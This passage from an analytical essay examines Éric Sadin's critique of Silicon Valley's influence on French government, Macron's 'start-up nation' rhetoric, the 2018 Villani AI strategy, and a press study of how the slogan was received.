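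The prefix in "self-colonisation" causes a different problem. It treats France as a single group submitting to its own decision, when the ministers and officials who chose the model are not the pupils, couriers and call-centre staff who live with it. Sadin's remark about colonial subjects who cooperated for gain would have served him better here. It describes a local elite that profits from an arrangement while others are harmed by it, which is the part of the colonial comparison that fits France best.

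The rest of the colonial metaphor fits badly. France has no foreign governor, and its parliament can abolish a label or close a fund, a choice that people under French colonial rule did not have. Sadin mentions that France was itself a great colonial power, but mainly for irony. His religious vocabulary of gospel, preachers and promised salvation suits a voluntary change of belief much better, so "conversion" would have been a more exact word, though a weaker title.

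Sadin's remedy does not match his diagnosis either. In *La silicolonización del mundo*, a review of the Spanish edition, Negro (2019) notes that the book ends by urging people not to buy or use certain devices, and calls this an idealist illusion that addresses citizens as mere consumers. If politicians lead the process with public money, people who refuse to buy a connected watch will still pay, through their taxes, for the start-up that makes it.

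## The start-up spirit in government: Sadin's case against Macron

Sadin seems to have rarely criticised Macron by name. He does not mention Macron in the extract from *La Silicolonisation du monde* or in the 2017 and 2018 interviews with Argentine newspapers that IHU Unisinos republished. In a long interview on artificial intelligence and politics in February 2019, nearly two years into Macron's presidency, he referred only to "politicians" and "socio-liberal governments".

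Sadin may still have named Macron elsewhere. He was writing for *Le Monde* and *Libération* in those years, and Jones and Sudlow (2022), in *A contemporary history of Silicon Valley as global heterotopia*, call him the most outspoken and most often cited critic of Silicon Valley in the French news media. A reporter probably asked him about the president. But the 2016 book does not judge Macron, although readers soon used it as if it did.

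### La Marea's column of April 2017

An early example is *¿Quién es Emmanuel Macron?*, an opinion column published in the Spanish magazine La Marea on 21 April 2017, two days before the first round of the presidential election. The columnist wrote that Sadin had seen better than anyone what lay behind Macron's ideas, and quoted a recent French essay by Sadin without giving its title.

The essay is almost certainly Sadin's *La silicolonisation du monde* (2016), subtitled "the irresistible expansion of digital liberalism". The columnist describes its subject as "the siliconisation of the world" and accuses Macron of "liberalismo numérique", a half-translated phrase that matches the subtitle.

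In the quoted passage, Sadin describes a new capitalism that presents itself as egalitarian because any entrepreneur can connect and flourish. He says it actually turns all of life into merchandise and automates the organisation of society. In a second passage, from *La Vie algorithmique*, he writes that the "dogma of innovation" legitimises technological power. Neither passage mentions Macron.

Every claim about Macron, then a candidate, is the columnist's own. The columnist predicted that Macron would hand citizens' data to new French "titans" of technology, much as the British health service had made an agreement with Google DeepMind. The columnist also warned that, once innovation was free, people who failed would no longer deserve the state's support.

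The columnist had biographical evidence. In 2014, after leaving his post as Hollande's adviser, Macron travelled to Silicon Valley with the idea of founding a technology start-up. As minister he toured Palo Alto to promote a bill on "new economic opportunities" and met Tim Cook of Apple and Astro Teller of Google X, Google's laboratory for long-range projects. The Élysée later dropped the bill.

So Macron fits Sadin's description of the political class well, but Hollande and several of his ministers fit it too.

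### The start-up spirit as a model for work

The start-up spirit is the belief that the start-up is the right model for work, public bodies and government. Sadin's objections to it as a model for work start with its gurus. In the 2016 extract, he writes that they have become the stars of professional conferences, and he imagines their saviour as a "spellbinding Merlin, ridiculously dressed in a Superman outfit". He thinks that investors and managers want someone with "vision" to vouch for the digital economy because nobody knows whether its promises will be met, and that the gurus' confident forecasts push sceptics to the margins.

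Sadin also rejects the promise that anyone can succeed, which is the point of the passage in *La Marea*. Macron came close to making that promise in April 2017, when he said that everyone could imagine creating a start-up. Some evidence supports Sadin. Champenois and colleagues cite a *Le Monde* article of November 2018 whose headline describes the world of the "start-up nation" as male, white and university-educated.

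Sadin complains more about obedience at work than about job insecurity. He told Clarín that companies reduce people to "robots of flesh". This is a fair complaint about some workplaces, but it isn't specific to start-ups. Amazon's warehouses, his usual example, belong to one of the largest employers in the world. A programmer at a ten-person start-up may instead have plenty of freedom but an employer that could soon fail. To connect the two cases, Sadin would have to argue that the programmer uses that freedom to build the systems that direct the warehouse worker.

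In his one remark about law, Sadin writes that France is dismantling many legal and political achievements, some of which it had created itself and which had inspired the world. He doesn't say which, though a reader in 2017 might have thought of the labour code, which Macron had promised to reform.

### The state in start-up mode

The economist Yann Algan and the senior official Thomas Cazenave published *L'État en mode start-up* ("The State in Start-up Mode") in 2016, with a preface by Macron. The idea was already present in the administration. Maxime Quijoux and Arnaud Saint-Martin, whom Champenois and colleagues quote, date the "state start-up" to 2013, the year after Hollande took office, and describe it as a way to transform the administration from inside. Its promoters wanted cheaper online public services that stayed close to users' needs.

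Sadin gave his fullest account of this kind of government in Jardinet's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the February interview on a website for software developers. He said that politicians want to use AI for "automated governance" in education, justice, transport and citizens' dealings with the administration, partly because it needs fewer staff. He thinks this explains their enthusiasm for open data, public records published for anyone to reuse. Governments release the data, companies build services on it, and the private sector ends up organising collective life. Sadin calls the result the "liquidation of politics", meaning the end of uncertain choices that people make after conflict and debate.

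A meeting Macron held as minister illustrates what worries Sadin. According to La Marea, Macron met Paul Duan, an entrepreneur who said that a job-matching algorithm could cut French unemployment by 10 per cent. People in France disagree about what causes unemployment and about remedies such as more spending on training, weaker job protection and a shorter working week. Duan's proposal avoids that disagreement by treating unemployment as a matching problem.

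A better match still helps the person who gets the job, and a government can offer the software while also holding the debate. Sadin's objection applies only when ministers use the software to avoid that debate. Open data can also work against ministers, since journalists and opposition deputies can use a ministry's published contracts to challenge it. Sadin does not consider this use in the interview.

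Sadin also says that automated governance fulfils the dream of the Saint-Simonians, followers of the early nineteenth-century French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon, who hoped that the sound administration of things would replace politics. If he is right, French officials who want to govern by algorithm can draw on a French tradition, and "self-colonisation" from California is at most half the explanation.

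### Macron's defence of the state

Macron had partly answered this criticism before he became a candidate. In his preface to Algan and Cazenave's book, he insists on keeping "the full sovereignty of public power". Institut Montaigne, a French think tank close to business, cites the preface as evidence that he did not intend the state to withdraw as soon as companies and civil society could take over. On this reading, start-up methods are meant to make the state more efficient while leaving it in charge.

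This counts against Sadin's claim that governments leave collective affairs to the private sector, but not against his claim that elected politicians and officials are themselves leading the change. A fully sovereign state could still let software decide who gets a university place or a benefit. For someone worried about losing human judgement, a powerful, efficient state with such systems might even be worse than a weak one.

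Macron's preface fits badly with his remark at VivaTech that entrepreneurs could achieve what no government could. Critics have found a similar distrust of politics in Sadin. Sutherland (2025) points out in *Technocritique and its limits* that the actions Sadin recommends are nearly all refusals and take place outside representative politics. Sutherland quotes David Forest, who wrote in a law journal in 2019 that Sadin can only rely on people to conduct their own affairs and so unwittingly returns to the "anti-political discourse of big tech".

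Forest's comparison is a little unfair, because Sadin wants people to bring evidence from workplaces, schools and hospitals into public debate. But neither Macron at VivaTech nor Sadin gave parliament much of a role.

### The AI strategy of March 2018

Macron presented France's artificial intelligence strategy at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018 and promised 1.5 billion euros of public money over his term. He drew on a report by Cédric Villani, a prize-winning mathematician and a deputy in Macron's party. Villani's team heard from 450 people in France and abroad, and another 1,600 took part in a public consultation. The report covers the economy and data, research, jobs and training, inclusion, the environment and ethics.

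In the 2019 interview, eleven months later, Sadin did not comment on the strategy. He spoke generally of rich countries investing "with the greatest haste" for fear of missing "the train of history", and named only the United States and China. The one Frenchman he criticised was Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who had taken part in the strategy's launch at the Collège de France. Sadin complained that LeCun always talked about AI's medical benefits and never about the techniques for interpreting behaviour that he designed for Facebook.

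Parts of the report still fit Sadin's account of government. The official summary, Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), begins with an economic policy built around data, which it treats as the usual starting point of any AI strategy. Sadin's theory also starts with data. Health was one of the report's priorities, and Sadin told Jardinet that the digital industry "intends to take over health". He expected automated diagnosis to lead to automated prescription, with drug companies paying for keywords as advertisers do on a search engine.

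Other parts of the Villani report do not fit Sadin's account. Villani's team did not think France and Europe necessarily needed a "European Google" and wanted them to invent their own model. It noted that the United States, China, Israel, Canada and Britain had developed AI in sometimes radically different ways. If that is right, countries have several models to choose from, and Sadin is wrong to treat Silicon Valley's as the only one that matters. He would presumably dismiss the differences as local variations.

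Sadin said in 2019 that the public debate AI required was not taking place. The hearings and the consultation are evidence against this, but not very strong evidence. Sixteen hundred people is a small number in a country of 67 million. The government was also asking how France should develop AI, whereas Sadin wanted people to be able to refuse some of it.

Sadin was just as dismissive of ethics, which he called "one of the great deceptions of our time". He was talking about Elon Musk and the industry's engineers, who he thinks invoke ethics as an easy way to look good. The charge would apply to a government whose ethics committee could only give advice, but not to a law that let people demand the reasons for an automated decision and have a human overturn it.

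The health part of the strategy tested Macron's promise of sovereignty. In the same speech, he announced a national health data platform, which opened at the end of 2019 on Microsoft's servers. The state owned the project and set the rules for access, but depended on one of the American companies whose power Sadin had been describing.

### A think tank's assessment in 2025

In October 2025, the think tank Institut Thomas More (2025) reviewed Macron's digital policy from a very different position. The review's author had argued in 2021 that European digital sovereignty was impossible. The review describes Macron's eight years of speeches as falling between political will and "incantations". It places the start-up nation's launch, "with great fanfare", in 2017 and 2018, together with VivaTech and Choose France, Macron's summit for foreign investors. It associates the next period, from 2018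 to 2021, with French and European regulation.

Sadin and the think tank would both mock the fanfare, but their criticisms are hard to combine. He fears that politicians are building Silicon Valley's spirit into the state. If much of what Macron said was incantation, they have had less success than he fears. The turn to regulation is also awkward for Sadin, because governments that had fully accepted the model would have had little reason to restrain the companies behind it. He now considers regulation an illusion, but to support that claim he would need to show that the French and European rules changed nothing.

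### "Start-up nation" in the press and in scholarship

The phrase "start-up nation" was poorly received. Champenois and colleagues searched nine French newspapers and magazines for articles linking Macron to it, and sorted the 210 they found by tone. Their search was set to begin in January 2016, but four of the articles date from 2015.

| Year | Negative | Descriptive | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
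| 2015–2016 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2017 | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| 2018 | 75 | 24 | 12 |
| 2019, to June | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 130 | 61 | 19 |

Negative articles were already a clear majority in 2017. Their share rose to about two-thirds in 2018, then fell to just over half in the first part of 2019.

Journalists almost never referred to Macron's original remarks. The researchers found no article that quoted a whole sentence from his speeches, and in 180 appearances "start-up nation" had no context at all. Writers kept the phrase in English, which made it sound pretentious, and attached it to whatever they were discussing. After the fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019, for example, the philosopher Bérénice Levet wrote in *Le Figaro* that Macron led a people with a long history, not a start-up nation.

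The phrase was used most seriously during the Yellow Vest protests against fuel taxes and the cost of living, which began in November 2018. Five of the nine titles connected the protests with the start-up nation, which they presented as worsening existing inequalities rather than causing the conflict. Patrick Vignal, a deputy in Macron's majority, drew a similar lesson that December. He told *Le Monde* that the majority had to stop talking like the human-resources director of the start-up nation, because some French people did not recognise themselves in it.

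Scholars were no less critical than the press and hardly more careful. Of 30 academic texts that mentioned both Macron and the phrase, 21 used it negatively, nine descriptively and none positively. Only four were mainly about the start-up nation, and two of those cited the speeches. The researchers repeated their search for July 2019 to February 2023 and found another 390 press articles. These were still largely ironic, although several treated the start-up nation as over.

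Champenois and colleagues conclude that "start-up nation" is an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a phrase with no fixed meaning that different people can fill with their own. They add that it is also "full" in a way, because it came to stand for an arrogant president and an unequal society. The second description seems more accurate for the press, since readers know roughly what a phrase means when 130 out of 210 articles use it as a reproach.

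Critics who quote "start-up nation" as proof that Macron wanted to run France like a company are often quoting other critics. This is a problem for anyone who treats the slogan as his programme, but less of one for Sadin, whose 2016 book attacks policies that existed whatever people called them. The study measures how people used the phrase, so it doesn't show that the policy lacked substance. Macron attached a visa and an innovation fund to the slogan.

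A related weakness is that Sadin takes the technology industry's boasts at face value, which Sutherland finds remarkable in someone so contemptuous of its rhetoric. Sadin writes of an "implacable alliance" of companies, political leaders, academics and interest groups, while Sutherland sees competing firms with often cynical motives. Sutherland is not defending the industry, and he thinks events have largely justified Sadin's pessimism.

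The press figures support Sutherland on this point. Sadin wrote in 2016 that enthusiasts' forecasts marginalise sceptics, but within two years sceptics were writing most of the articles about the start-up nation. However, Bpifrance's fund and the visa continued despite their mockery of the slogan.
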